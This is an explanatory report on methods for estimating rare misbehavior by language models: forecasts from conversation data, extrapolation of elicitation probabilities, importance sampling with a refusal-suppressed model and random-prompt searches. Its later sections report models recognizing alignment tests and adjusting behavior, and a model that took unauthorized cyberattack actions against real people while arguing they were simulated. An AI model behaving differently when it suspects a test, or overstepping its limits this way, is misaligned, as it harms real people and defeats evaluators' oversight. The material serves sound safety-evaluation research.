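#### Testing without the company's data

Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models misbehaved less, compared with 50% for guessing.

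The grader also normally reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), which companies often keep private. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for the deceptive kinds of misbehavior was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor can therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, at least for ChatGPT. WildChat consists of older ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a poorer guide to another company's model.

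### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues address behaviors too rare to appear in a test. Because a language model's output is random, they use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the behavior. A test with one answer per query records only whether that answer was harmful, so two queries may both get safe answers even if one has a one in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one in a billion chance.

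Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The method measures how quickly the highest values grow within a small test and assumes that the same pattern continues. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n:

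$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the second formula with −b, which is a slip.) The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, choose a larger n and convert the score back into a probability:

$$p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when n grew tenfold, and if the straight line continues, it halves again with every further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers in the test, but should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that gets a harmful answer one time in ten.

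The forecast is sensitive to the few measurements it uses. If the second measurement were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to about 1%.

#### Forecast errors

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the probabilities of its tokens without generating any answers.

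The new method's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The new method was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast can be very wrong. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

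The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

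Another experiment is closer to how agents behave. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. A forecast matters most when the model is more likely to choose the safe answer under every set of instructions in the test. In those cases, the forecast of the highest probability of an unsafe answer was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The researchers warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

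All these forecasts rely on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, so they can't predict failures on kinds of query missing from the test. The experiments also covered deployments only up to 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating to a deployment a million times as large.

### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

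Measuring the probability of one sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful information. Testers can instead generate many answers to each query and count the harmful ones, but this takes a lot of computation when harmful answers are rare. Checking only one answer per query can miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

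To avoid generating so many answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, generated answers from this unsafe version, and corrected the estimate for the change. The method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas that many from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. It matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

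The result applies only to the exact wording of the request. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but the chance was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

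Angell and colleagues therefore combined results from many queries to forecast the worst case among new ones, and the forecasts were accurate. However, they split the reworded requests at random into a test set and a deployment set, so most deployment queries were probably rewordings of requests in the test set. Real users also ask about things that no test request resembles.

#### RARETRAP's artificial prompts

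*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model misbehaves across many prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only black-box access to the model. It turns a list of random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, which need not make sense, using a second model's representation of tokens as points in space. This second model is called the surrogate. For open-weight models, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the answer depends only on the prompt.

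The researchers looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition, both of which waste computing power. They find rare cases in stages. In one experiment, they gave 1,000 random prompts to the model Qwen3-14B, and the longest tenth of its answers had at least 440 tokens. They made small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts until they had 1,000 prompts with answers at least that long, and the longest tenth now had at least 645 tokens. After they repeated the process, 33.1% of the answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of the three shares:

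$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331 \approx 0.0033$$

This took 2,800 answers. Ordinary sampling would have produced about nine cases from that many answers, so the reduction in sampling is modest here, though it is greater for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the estimate was about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 answers.

Eshra and colleagues say that these probabilities are not deployment rates, because no user draws prompts from this distribution. Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all of its first 200 prompts, which nobody would expect in ordinary use. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. Changing the surrogate also changes the distribution, which can change the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. A developer can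 use the figures to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but not to predict how often customers will see the problem.

The four methods hold different things fixed, so their figures are not interchangeable:

| Method | Held fixed | What the result describes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | openings of real conversations | the rate of misbehavior in similar use | conversation records |
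| Jones and colleagues | the distribution of queries | the risk when there are many more queries | token probabilities, or many answers per query |
| Angell and colleagues | one query | the chance of a harmful answer to it | the model's weights |
| Eshra and colleagues | an artificial distribution of prompts | the rate of misbehavior on those prompts | queries only |

### Models that recognize tests

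All these methods assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete conversation and asked which of the two it came from. They also used monitors to search the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would check or grade its work.

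| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about checking or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating the grader | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

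The copy relied mainly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations are hard to tell from real ones because everything except the last reply is real.

The first column covers what the model can tell when asked, and the other two cover what it writes unprompted, which is more relevant to its behavior. The 26.8% is an average over 15 sets of tests, and nearly all of it comes from one set, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the figure was 44%. Recognition also seemed to affect the model's decisions. The monitors rated the influence of reasoning about checking or grading on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings averaged 50 in the scheming tests and 73 in the cheating tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. These ratings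 are reliable only if the chain of thought accurately and completely reflects the model's reasoning, and a model could recognize a test without writing about it.

Replayed conversations rarely look like tests to the model, but they also rarely contain the unusual situations in which an agent could do serious harm. Developers can write tests for those situations, but the model will often recognize them as tests, so good behavior in them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

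#### METR's review of Anthropic's methods

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior in general. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

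The low estimate is therefore no more reassuring than finding no failures with a search method that has never been tried on a policy known to have them. Confidence based on a model's limited capability is also temporary, because it weakens with each stronger model.

The review also has limits. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the text, although METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

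#### A model that called an action harmful and took it

In July 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about one in five, a tester would need only 13 random runs of the same kind for a 95% chance of seeing such actions at least once.

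To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. In its reasoning, the model often used invalid arguments to claim that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

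An evaluator who only asked questions could therefore have concluded from the model's correct answers that it would respect the limits, but those answers did not predict its actions. This is a practical example of the weakness that Jones and colleagues saw in their multiple-choice questions, and it suggests that testers should watch what an agent does with its tools over a whole task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model thought that nothing was real. In this case the people were real, and the model had no good reason to think otherwise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but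 they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.
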